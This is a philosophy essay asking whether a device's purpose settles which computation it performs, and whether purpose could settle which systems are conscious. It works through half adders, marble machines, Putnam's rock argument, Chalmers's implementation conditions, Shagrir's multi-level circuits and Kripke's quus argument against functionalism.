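# Whether purpose settles what a physical system computes, and whether it could settle what is conscious

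## What it means to say that a device adds

The philosophy of computation studies what it is for a physical thing, such as a pocket calculator or a brain, to carry out a computation. One standing problem is that the same circuit can count as computing different things, depending on how people interpret its parts. A common answer is that purpose determines what a device computes, so a calculator adds because it is for adding. Many philosophers of mind hold that a mental state's function, whatever its material, makes it the state it is. Together these ideas suggest that purpose might also determine which physical systems have experiences. The main objection is that experiences differ from sums, because a person can be in pain, and can tell that they are, without anyone treating them as being in pain.

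The half adder is one of the simplest electrical devices that people describe as adding. It has two switches, each standing for a binary digit, 0 or 1, and two lights that show the total in binary. The green light shows the right-hand digit, which counts ones, and the red light shows the left-hand digit, which counts twos. (Engineers call these digits the sum and the carry.) With both switches at 0, the wiring leaves both lights off, and the total is zero. With one switch at 1, it turns on only the green light, and the total is one. With both at 1, it turns on only the red light, which gives 10, binary for two. *Domino Computation*, a hobbyist's plan for doing the same job with toppling dominoes, has the same table of inputs and outputs, and notes that two half adders chained together can add three digits.

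A marble adding machine gets to these totals without electricity. Woodgears' *Binary marble adding machine* describes one built by the woodworker Matthias Wandel. It has a row of wooden toggles, each tilted to the left for 0 or to the right for 1. A marble that lands on a left-tilted toggle rolls off to the right, tips the toggle and sticks there, so the toggle stores a 1. A marble that lands on a right-tilted toggle rolls off to the left and tips it back, which frees the marble stuck there. The new marble then drops onto the next toggle as the carry, where it counts for twice as much. Two marbles dropped one after the other on the ones toggle leave it at 0 and the twos toggle at 1, which is binary 10 again.

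The online essay *Pondering computation in the real world* says of each machine that "this circuit computes addition." It is hard to find a physical property the two share that makes the remark true. In this respect adders differ from most other devices that people can make out of various materials. In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle points out that a carburettor can be brass or steel but has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. A computer needs only states that people can treat as 0s and 1s.

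The essay then keeps the half adder's wiring the same but swaps the labels on its lights, so that red now shows the ones and green the twos.

| Switches | Red light | Green light | Green as ones, red as twos | Red as ones, green as twos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | off | on | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | off | on | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | on | off | 2 | 1 |

The outputs 0, 1, 1, 2 have become 0, 2, 2, 1. This is no longer addition, though the outputs still follow a rule (double the sum, divide by three and keep the remainder). This kind of change is called a relabelling. It swaps the symbols that people assign to physical states, but changes neither the physics nor the grouping, meaning the decision about which physical states count as the same state, such as how bright a light must be to count as on. The marble machine can be relabelled too, and in his explanation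 on Woodgears, Wandel assigns its digits with the words "If we interpret".

One reader commented on the essay that pairings of colours with numbers are arbitrary and that nothing should depend on them. On that view, the device does the same calculation under both labellings, so that calculation is not specifically addition.

### Three senses of "function"

People who discuss such cases use "function" in at least three senses, and the half adder has a function in each of them.

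A mathematical function is a rule that pairs each input with one output. Addition is a function, and so is the rule that yields 0, 2, 2, 1. Such rules have no location and cannot break down.

A state's causal role is what causes it and what it causes, whether or not any of this serves a purpose. The green light's causal role includes coming on when exactly one switch is at 1 and warming the air around the bulb. Everything physical has causal roles. In *The Mind as Neural Software*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives the example of an opaque body, which takes in light of all wavelengths and gives back some of it, plus heat.

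A thing's purpose is what it is for, and the thing can succeed or fail at it. The philosopher David Papineau (2007) describes a function, in this sense, as an effect that a thing is designed or supposed to produce. Piccinini, following Jerry Fodor, explains that the function of an engine's camshaft is to lift the valves, while the noise it makes is a side effect. Because the adding machine has a purpose, its failures count as errors. When a marble bounced out of an early version, Wandel called the result "a computational error", a description that would make no sense for a marble rolling down a hill.

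Exploring Binary's *The Binary Marble Adding Machine* describes a case that separates this last sense from the physics. The machine has six toggles, so the highest number it can show is 63. To subtract 31 from 31, the user enters 31 and then 33, which is how a six-digit binary machine represents minus 31. The full total of 64 would need a seventh toggle, so the machine loses the last carry and shows 0. That result is correct if the user is subtracting 31 from 31 but wrong if the user is adding 31 and 33, although the marbles fall in exactly the same way.

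The mathematical function, the causal roles and the purpose can each change or be absent while another stays the same. Swapping the labels on the half adder changes the mathematical function but none of the causal roles. Cutting the wire to the red light changes the causal roles, but the device is still for adding, which is why its owner will want to repair it. A rockfall might by chance channel rainwater in the half adder's pattern, and the rocks would then have the same causal roles but no purpose.

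In ordinary talk, people switch between these senses without noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, written by Thomas Polger, explains that what makes something a key is "what it does, or could do, or is supposed to do", and counts all of these as its functions, though Polger warns that the "supposed to" needs explaining. Mixing the senses is harmless for keys, but it makes a hard question about minds look easy. Someone might reason that a device computes whatever function it has, that a thing's function is what it is for, that pain is a functional state, and that what a creature feels therefore depends on what its states are for. This reasoning uses "function" in three senses and doesn't connect them. The first premise is about mathematical functions, the second is about purposes, and most philosophers who call pain a functional state are referring to its causal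 role.

### Implementation, functionalism and experience

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. The simplest account of implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* credits to Hilary Putnam, requires a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation. Whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the system must go from a physical state mapped to the first into a physical state mapped to the second. The half adder meets this requirement for addition. For example, whenever its switches are in the positions mapped to 1 and 1, its lights go into the state mapped to 2. With the labels swapped, it also meets the requirement for the other rule, and even a single logic gate, the smallest part of such a circuit, can meet it for two different rules. Many philosophers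 therefore add conditions, such as that the earlier physical state must cause the later one.

Functionalism is the view that mental states are what they are because of their causal role, computation or purpose, not their material. Polger compares them to mousetraps, which can be made of almost anything that catches mice, and contrasts them with diamonds, which have to be carbon. The usual example is pain, which a simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. A certain kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans. On this view, if something made of silicon played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy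 stresses, functionalists claim that having the function is all there is to being that state. This is a stronger claim than that pain is useful or has effects, which almost anyone would grant.

This definition of pain refers only to causes and effects. Other functionalists base their accounts on purpose, as Aristotle did. He took the soul to be whatever enables a living body to fulfil its defining purpose, as the form of an axe is whatever enables it to cut. Elliott Sober argued in *Panglossian functionalism and the philosophy of mind* (1985) that some criticisms of functionalism lose their force if "function" means purpose rather than a state of an abstract computing machine.

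Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state. Its slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. Piccinini divides the view into the functionalist claim that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain and the claim that this organisation is computational. He argues that a person can accept either claim without the other.

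A state is phenomenally conscious, or an experience, if there is something it is like to be in it, in the phrase Thomas Nagel made famous. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a half adder. Functionalism may be true of beliefs and memories without being true of experience, and some philosophers accept it only for beliefs. William Rapaport's *A Role for Qualia* (2022) presents the difficulty as three statements that each seem true but cannot all be true: the mental is functional; qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are mental; and qualia are not functional.

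A thing's features can be observer-relative, relational or intrinsic. A feature is observer-relative if a thing has it only because someone regards, uses or labels it in a certain way. Money is the standard example. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes Searle contrasting money, marriage and property with mountains. If everybody stopped treating banknotes as money, they would be just printed paper. A feature is relational if it depends on things outside its bearer, such as history or surroundings, whether or not anyone observes them. A woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter gives birth, even if nobody ever learns that she and the baby are related. A feature is intrinsic if it depends only on how the thing itself is, so that an exact physical duplicate shares it. An exact duplicate of the grandmother, assembled this morning, would have the same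 mass but would not be a grandmother, because she would have no children.

Searle uses a different test in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, where a feature is intrinsic if it exists independently of any observer. Being a grandmother would pass this test. Searle's example of a feature that fails is being a bathtub, since the object has its mass whatever anyone thinks but is a bathtub only because people assign it that function. Searle holds that consciousness is intrinsic, like mass, and that computation depends on observers, like being a bathtub, except where a conscious mind is itself doing the computing.

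### The reasoning and the objection to it

With the senses of "function" kept apart, the route from adding machines to experience has four steps.

1. The physical facts about a device leave open which mathematical function it computes. The half adder's wiring is the same whether its outputs are 0, 1, 1, 2 or 0, 2, 2, 1.
2. The device's purpose closes the question. People build half adders in order to add, so the reading on which the device adds is the correct one.
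3. Experience is a matter of function. A creature feels pain because its states carry out a certain computation or serve a certain purpose, and not because of what they are made of.
4. So purpose could settle which physical systems have experiences, and which experiences they have.

If being in pain consists in carrying out some computation, and the physical facts about a brain do not fix which computations it carries out, then those facts do not fix whether anyone is in pain, and something else must. Purpose apparently fixed which computation the half adder carries out. Brains have no builder or owner to give them a purpose, but neither do hearts, and biologists still say that hearts are for pumping blood. Several theories of purpose try to explain this.

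The objection to carrying the answer over to experience makes two claims.

- Experience needs no one to assign it. A half adder may need someone to settle which light means what, but a toothache hurts whether or not anybody, the dentist included, regards the patient as being in pain.
- The subject of an experience can verify it from the inside. The patient does not have to look up what the nerve signals are for, or ask how an observer would label them, in order to know that the tooth hurts.

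People often claim together that an experience doesn't depend on an observer and that the person having it can be certain of it. The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi did so in a letter to The New York Review of Books about a review by Searle, with whom they otherwise disagreed. They wrote that "experience exists as an absolute fact, not relative to an observer", and in the same sentence appealed to the certainty of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But the first claim is about what an experience depends on, while the second is about how someone knows about it.

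Someone can hold either claim without the other. The online essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* assumes that there is an objective fact about whether a given physical process has an experience, but this does not require the process to be able to check. Rapaport relies on the inside view. Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box with something in it called a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box, so people could use the word even if a box were empty. Rapaport insists in reply that there is at least a beetle in his own.

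Outside the philosophy of mind, it is easy to find cases where one of the two claims holds without the other. A mountain has its height without anyone assigning it, but the mountain cannot verify anything. A child who decides that a stick is a sword knows without asking anyone that it is a sword in this game, but it is one only because the child says so.

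## Why the physical facts leave a computation open

Swapping the labels on two lights gave the half adder a second reading. Hilary Putnam and John Searle went further and argued that almost any object, even a rock or a wall, carries out every computation. Many philosophers have tried to avoid that conclusion by setting conditions on what counts as implementing a computation. These conditions work fairly well for excluding rocks and walls, but some ordinary circuits meet all of them under more than one reading.

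### Rocks and walls

Searle gives an informal version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because somewhere in the wall the molecules are moving in a pattern that matches the program's structure. If the wall is big enough, he adds, it is running every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle offers no proof, as Shagrir (2022) points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, but Jack Copeland later supplied one. Copeland's proof allows a computer's memory cell to correspond to different parts of the wall at different moments.

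Putnam popularized computational functionalism in the 1960s but turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). The book's appendix gives a detailed proof of his theorem, which Giunti (2017) quotes in *What is a physical realization*: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one affected by its surroundings. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one.

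The automaton in Putnam's example has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock are always acting on it.
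2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 to 12:01, and call the collection s1. Do the same for each later minute, up to s7. Since no total state recurs, the collections do not overlap.
3. Define a physical state *a* as being in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7, and a physical state *b* as being in s2 or s4 or s6.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
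|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Joined state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Whenever the automaton goes from A to B, the rock goes from *a* to *b*, and whenever the automaton returns to A, the rock returns to *a*. If implementation requires only a mapping that preserves the transitions, the rock has implemented the automaton. The same argument works for any rock and any automaton. For a machine that cycles through three states, s1, s4 and s7 could make up the state for A, s2 and s5 the state for B, and s3 and s6 the state for C. A longer program needs only more and shorter intervals.

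The proof covers automata without inputs or outputs. Putnam knew that a rock lacks a person's inputs and outputs, if these have to be physical things such as sounds and movements. But then anything with the right inputs and outputs would also have every inner organisation that could connect them, so functionalism would amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways.

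If the theorem were right, much of computer science would also make no sense. Shagrir gives the example of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. People have worked hard to find faster methods for this, but a rock would already be running the slow and fast methods at once. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use the theorem to argue against machine consciousness.

A natural objection is that *a* and *b* are not real states of the rock, only lists of unrelated states joined by "or". Chalmers does not rely on this objection because he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it, and anyone who thinks that having a mind is an objective matter would need one. Even a legitimate state, such as a computer's memory cell being at 1, covers countless arrangements of electrons.

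### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers objects instead that the rock goes from *a* to *b* only by luck. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a total state that belongs to none of the seven collections. Putnam had argued that *a* does determine *b*, since a being who knew the rock's exact state and everything that later acted on it could work out what it would do next. Chalmers replies that the being shouldn't be allowed to use the later influences, because the next state obviously follows once they are given. To implement the rule that A leads to B, a machine has to go from *a* to *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there.

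The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the states an automaton doesn't enter during the run. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, each leading to the other. The rock was never in a state mapped to C, and the proof gives no reason to think it would have gone on to D if it had been. The rock matches only a trace, the series of states that the automaton goes through on one run. A pocket calculator used only to add 2 and 2 is different, because it would have shown 7 if someone had entered 3 and 4 to be added.

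Chalmers requires the mapping to cover every state of the automaton, and requires that the system would follow each rule if it were in the corresponding state. He then shows that a very simple system can meet this requirement. Imagine a rock that contains a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it has (a mark on the rock could serve as the dial). The state [2, 1] is the one in which the clock is at its second tick and the dial is at 1. Now take an automaton that alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. With the dial at 1, the rock runs through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, which the mapping assigns to A, B, A. With the dial at 2, it would run through [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2], which the mapping assigns to C, D, C. Every state now has a counterpart and every transition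 is reliable. A rock with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Adding a part that records all inputs extends the result to automata with inputs and outputs, so a rock with a recording device could count, in Shagrir's example, as running a test for prime numbers.

In the automata discussed so far, each state has no internal structure. Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of substates, such as the contents of all the cells in a computer's memory, and the rules determine each new substate from the earlier ones. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate part for each substate, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require.

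The marble adding machine, for example, has six toggles that can be in 64 combinations, and each marble takes the machine from one combination to the next. If each combination is treated as one unstructured state, a pointer that moves one place round a 64-mark dial with each marble does everything the automaton requires. But in the machine, a marble tips the twos toggle only if the ones toggle is at 1, and the fours toggle only if the ones and twos toggles are both at 1. Tipping the ones toggle by hand therefore changes what the next marble will do to the twos toggle. Neither the pointer nor a rock with a clock and a dial has six parts that depend on each other in this way.

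WordStar has far more parts than the marble machine. For the wall to run it, regions of the wall would have to stand in for the memory cells, and a change in one region would have to produce the right changes in certain others and leave the rest unchanged. A pattern of molecules that happens to match one run of the program gives us no reason to think the wall meets these conditions. Shagrir concludes that the existing proofs about rocks and walls fail once these conditions are required, and that, as far as he knows, nobody has produced a new proof that succeeds.

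Chalmers accepts that some openness remains. On his account every object implements some automaton, even if only a trivial one with a single state. Shagrir finds this harmless, because everything also has mass, and mass is still an objective feature of the world. The imprecision in Chalmers's conditions for implementation is a bigger problem. He suggests that parts must be in separate places to count as separate, but admits that this may exclude some genuine computers. He also suggests that the physical states that count as one computational state should have something natural in common, but admits that he can't say precisely what. Critics such as Matthias Scheutz think that, without a rule for which physical states can be grouped together, many kinds of objects would still carry out computations that nobody intended.

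Other critics reject the repair altogether. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends free mapping with the example of a person working through a program for adding 2 and 1 with pencil and paper. No line on the paper causes the next, yet this is a textbook example of carrying out a program. Schweizer also imagines someone who follows each instruction only if a coin lands heads, and whose coin lands heads every time. Chalmers could answer that the computing system is the person together with the paper, and that someone who obeys a rule only on heads is not reliably following it, even if the page ends up the same. Schweizer replies that nobody has grounds for assuming that a person's choices follow physical regularities resembling the program. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion and argues from a weaker one, that every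 open system goes through the trace of a given automaton over a limited time.

Schweizer thinks that two acceptable readings of a device are enough to show that there is no objective fact about which computation it is "actually" performing. Devices with two acceptable readings are easy to find, so his argument does not depend on the claim that rocks run every program.

### One gate with two labellings

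Bishop and Nasuto describe a logic gate with two inputs and one output, in an argument they credit to Spencer and colleagues (2013). The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V as 1, 0 V as 0 | 0 V as 1, 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
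| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 5 volts counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If 0 volts counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. Chalmers's conditions do not distinguish between these readings, because both readings cover all four combinations of inputs, whether or not they ever occur, and treat each wire as a separate part. The input voltages cause the same output voltage under either labelling.

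If people may also label each wire independently, so that 5 volts is 1 on one wire and 0 on another, the gate has eight readings. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, and these eight are the ones that output 1 for exactly one or exactly three of the four input combinations. No labelling turns the gate into XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, because XOR outputs 1 for two of the four combinations.

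Bishop and Nasuto note that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a system grows, probably because the wires of a large circuit connect its gates, so a label on one gate's output is also a label on the next gate's input. But swapping 0 and 1 on every wire at once always gives another consistent reading. The swap turns most functions, like AND, into different ones, though it leaves a few unchanged, such as the majority of three inputs.

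### A circuit with three levels

Shagrir devised a circuit in which even the physical states to be labelled are unclear, unlike those in the gate with two voltages. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, present it with three voltage ranges of 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 volts. The output is in the low range if both inputs are, in the high range if both inputs are, and in the middle range otherwise.

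| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 V | 1–2 V | 1–2 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1–2 V | 3–4 V | 3–4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1–2 V | 5–6 V | 3–4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3–4 V | 1–2 V | 3–4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 3–4 V | 3–4 V | 3–4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 3–4 V | 5–6 V | 3–4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 5–6 V | 1–2 V | 3–4 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
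| 5–6 V | 3–4 V | 3–4 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 5–6 V | 5–6 V | 5–6 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If 1–4 volts counts as 0 and 5–6 volts as 1, the circuit computes AND. If 1–2 volts counts as 0 and 3–6 volts as 1, it computes OR. The lower voltages stand for 0 and the higher ones for 1 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels.

Unlike Putnam's rock, the circuit behaves reliably for all nine combinations of inputs, and each of its computational states is an unbroken range of voltages. Real electronic devices distinguish 0 from 1 in the same way, with a threshold between them. Shagrir argues that both readings satisfy Chalmers's conditions, as well as critics' further demands that the states be natural and similar.

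Another of Shagrir's circuits computes AND under both groupings. Its output is low if either input is low, high if both are high, and in the middle range otherwise. When both inputs are in the middle range, so is the output. Grouping the middle range with low makes this event the step from 0 and 0 to 0, while grouping it with high makes it the step from 1 and 1 to 1. So changing the grouping can change which step the circuit is carrying out at that moment, even when the function stays the same.

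The physical facts also leave open what larger devices compute. A half adder consists of an AND gate (for the red light) and an XOR gate (for the green one) with the same two inputs. The nine-row circuit can serve as the AND gate. For the XOR gate, Shagrir describes a three-level circuit whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. Together, the two circuits are a half adder if the middle range is grouped with low, but a pair of OR gates if it is grouped with high. When both inputs are high, the outputs are 1 and 0 under the first grouping, and 1 and 1 under the second.

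Shagrir concludes that, for any automaton, however large, an engineer could build a device that implements both it and another automaton with as many gates. He doesn't claim that every device is like this. He also cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, that if a circuit has five or more such gates, the chance that its two readings are really the same function is close to zero.

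We could avoid choosing between AND and OR by saying that the circuit, which has three ranges, computes the function with nine rows, and that AND and OR are rough summaries of it. Several philosophers have proposed something like this. Joe Dewhurst identifies the computation with the physical table itself, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo with the pattern in the table, whatever the voltages are. Shagrir objects that this would separate devices that everyone treats as doing the same computation. An adder built from two-level gates would compute something different from one built from three-level circuits, even though both are sold as adders. And if a circuit turned out to respond slightly differently to 1 volt and to 2 volts, it would compute something different from what its makers thought.

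This objection has force against anyone who wants to keep the ordinary way of sorting computers, but it is weaker against someone willing to give that up and say that the two companies sell different computers that are good for the same job. Shagrir's verdict on the adders already takes into account what people use them for.

### Relabelling and grouping

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that how to group physical states and how to label the groups are two problems, which philosophers have tended to treat as one. The nine-row circuit has both problems, and they combine.

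| | Higher voltages as 1 | Higher voltages as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle grouped with low | AND | OR |
| Middle grouped with high | OR | AND |

OR appears twice in this table, but the two cases differ. In the first two rows of the nine-row table, the outputs are 1–2 volts and 3–4 volts. These count as the same output if the middle range is grouped low, and as different outputs if it is grouped high. Swapping 0 and 1 cannot change that, because two outputs that were the same before the swap are the same after it.

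Different groupings can also correspond to different surrounding equipment. A lamp that lights at 3 volts or more would come on in eight of the nine rows, and one that needs 5 volts would come on in only one. Calling 5 volts "0" would not change how either lamp behaves. But the equipment does not always settle the grouping. Fresco and colleagues connect their circuit to a robotic arm that moves by up to 45 degrees, by 45 to 90 degrees or by more than 90, depending on the output. Whether the circuit computes AND or OR then depends on whether the middle range is grouped with the largest, as moving, or with the smallest, as not moving.

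Gualtiero Piccinini thinks only grouping is a real problem. He calls relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" (quoted by Fresco and colleagues) because it changes neither how a system works nor what it can do. The reader who commented that nothing should depend on the colours of the half adder's lights made much the same point. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf disagree. They hold that, except in special cases, a system's physical behaviour does not determine which function it computes, and they urge caution in neuroscience about explaining what a part of the brain does by naming a function.

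The disagreement is partly about what kind of thing a device computes. If it computes a mathematical function, relabelling matters, because AND and OR are different functions and the labels determine which one the device computes. Piccinini's position works better if a device computes a pattern that AND and OR share. That view is coherent and fits the engineering. But if relabelling makes no difference to the computation, the half adder computes something that addition has in common with the rule for the swapped lights, and the fact that it adds is not part of its computation.

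### What is left for purpose to settle

Chalmers's conditions already rule out rocks that run WordStar, so purpose is not needed for that. A device's causal structure determines which readings it supports, and nobody can make the two-level gate compute XOR by wanting it to. Purpose would have to settle which of the supported readings is correct. For the three-level circuit, it would have to settle whether the middle range belongs with the low range, with the high range or in a class of its own. For the half adder, it would have to settle which light stands for ones and which for twos, if adding is to be a fact about the device. Someone who agrees with Piccinini about relabelling does not need purpose to label the lights, but still needs it to classify the middle range.

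Shagrir argues that nothing inside the circuit can settle which computation it performs, because its intrinsic properties are the same under every competing reading. He suggests that what the states represent settles it instead. If a circuit's low and middle outputs both stand for apples and its high output stands for oranges, the middle range should be grouped with the low one. He imagines engineers moving a sensor from a visual task to an auditory one, where the same voltages fit a different grouping. He thinks the sensor then performs a different computation, although nothing inside it has changed. Someone who thinks purpose settles the computation, rather than representation, could describe the same case as a change in what the sensor is for.

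Schweizer goes further and concludes that a computation depends on a human observer, as being a table depends on human practices. But a device can have several readings even if no observer decides which one is correct. Its history might favour one reading whether or not anyone knew about that history. The computation would then be relational, like being a grandmother, but not observer-relative. Whether a purpose could be a fact of this kind depends on where purposes come from.

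## Malfunction and where purposes come from

When the marble adding machine runs out of toggles and shows 0 for 31 plus 33, its user will call this a mistake. But 0 is the right answer if the rule is to add the numbers, divide by 64 and keep the remainder. If a toggle jams, the machine's outputs will fit some other, odder rule just as exactly. As long as we describe a device only by what its parts do, we can always find some function that it computes without error.

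Miscomputation, or computation that goes wrong, therefore needs a standard that the device can fail to meet. The machine's purpose supplies one. It is for adding, so 0 is an error. This is probably the strongest reason for bringing purpose into an account of computation. A philosopher can accept that a logic gate is AND under one labelling and OR under another, but it is much harder to give up the difference between a working calculator and a broken one.

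### Kripke's machine argument

The philosopher Saul Kripke built an argument against functionalism on this point. He published it only as a long footnote in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and expanded it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains it from a transcript of one of the lectures. In that lecture Kripke was speaking for himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the 1982 book instead presents Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke.

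The argument is easiest to follow with a function that Kripke invented for the book and called "quus". Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives the definition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant quus, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, and if they meant quus, the answer in keeping with their past usage is 5. It doesn't help if they once said to themselves "I mean plus, not quus", because the sceptic can ask what they meant by those words. Most people have added larger numbers, but the sceptic can make the same argument using a larger number, since everyone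 has some number beyond which they have never gone.

Kripke raises the same question about machines. Suppose a functionalist says that someone who multiplies in their head is running a certain routine, and that the routine counts as multiplication because it gives the product of any two numbers. Kripke points out that a brain, like any real computer, has a limited memory, and that no machine with a limited memory gives the product for every pair of numbers. (Adding is easier. A machine that takes in two numbers digit by digit, starting from the right, has to remember only the carry, so a small memory will do for numbers of any length. Multiplying longer numbers takes more memory.)

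The functionalist may answer that the brain imperfectly carries out an ideal program that assumes unlimited memory. But real machines also jam, overheat and wear out, so what a machine does over its lifetime fits many ideal programs equally well. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which yields the product for inputs below some number N and zero for the rest. He makes N a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so nobody should ever meet a case where nultiplication differs from multiplication.

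Whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program we take the machine to be running. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and physics has had no place for what things are supposed to do since the scientific revolution. This is Kripke's response to the claim that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction, and Burgess regards it as the most important point in the discussion.

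| Output for 68 and 57 | If the machine is for adding | If the machine is for quadding |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | correct | malfunction |
| 5 | malfunction | correct |

So "malfunctions" is incomplete in the way "is to the left" is, because a machine has to malfunction as something, such as an adder or a quadder. Whether it malfunctions as an adder may well be a physical fact, and so may whether it malfunctions as a quadder, but the physical facts do not include its being an adder in the first place. Feser gives the example of an eccentric program for which a gear that sticks is working correctly and a gear that turns freely is at fault.

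Nobody notices the gap with an ordinary calculator, because people designed it to add, and we can ask them or read the manual. Kripke contrasts the calculator with an object that fell from the sky, which has no designer whose intentions could settle what it computes.

### From calculators to brains

Functionalists compare brains to computers, but Kripke argues that the comparison fails without a designer. No human engineer designed the brain, and functionalists are generally unwilling to say that a god did. If nobody designed it, then on his account there is no fact about which of its outputs are errors, and so no fact about which program it runs. A person's beliefs and meanings therefore cannot consist in the brain's running a program. Feser adds that a divine programmer would not help, because the meaning of our thoughts would then lie outside us, as the meaning of a sentence lies outside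 the ink.

Kripke aimed the argument at belief and meaning, which many people regard as functionalism's strong points. He thought it was unnecessary for pain, because he believed that a functional role can't yield a sensation and took that objection to be familiar already.

Burgess does not see how the machine argument applies even to versions of functionalism that define a mental state by its causal role. On those versions, pain is a state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing. If "tends to" means only "usually does", this definition doesn't depend on what the state is supposed to do, so the argument doesn't apply.

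### Replies to Kripke

Several readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could open the machine and look, since a quadding circuit would need a part that checks whether a number has reached 57 and an adding circuit has no such part. The wiring, together with the temperature and the state of the battery, does determine whether the display will show 125 or 5, but not which of these would be the error. Another reader had a calculator that shows "Error" for totals above 10^99, and asked who could say whether it is an adder that fails at that point or a device for adding smaller numbers and reporting "Error" for larger ones. We also can't assume that a part that burns out has failed, since people build fuses to burn out.

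Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the usual account of what it is to compute a function needs only a minor and natural addition, a restriction to normal operating conditions, so what a machine does when it overheats doesn't count. Jeff Buechner, who defended Kripke in a 2011 exposition of the lectures, finds appeals to normal conditions circular. In Feser's summary, Buechner argues that we must already have decided that the machine is for adding, not quadding, before we can say what it would have done without the malfunction.

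Whether the reply is circular depends on what "normal" means. If normal conditions are those in which the machine does what it is supposed to do, Buechner is right that it is circular. But an engineer can also specify normal conditions as a range of temperatures and voltages, without mentioning any function, which avoids the circularity. Normal conditions in this second sense don't separate success from error, however. The marble machine gives 0 for 31 and 33 even when every toggle works, and a calculator with a wrongly connected wire gives wrong answers at room temperature. On this reading, Stabler's addition may explain how a breakable device can compute a function, but not why a well-maintained device with a design fault is making mistakes.

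Followers of the philosopher David Lewis can reply without appealing to purpose. They think some distinctions belong to nature itself, and that addition is natural in this sense while quaddition isn't, so a device whose behaviour roughly fits both is computing addition. Burgess, who describes the idea, can respond only with an incredulous stare. Even if the idea is true, it doesn't settle every case, because AND and OR are equally natural, and the remainder rule that the marble machine follows is nearly as natural as addition.

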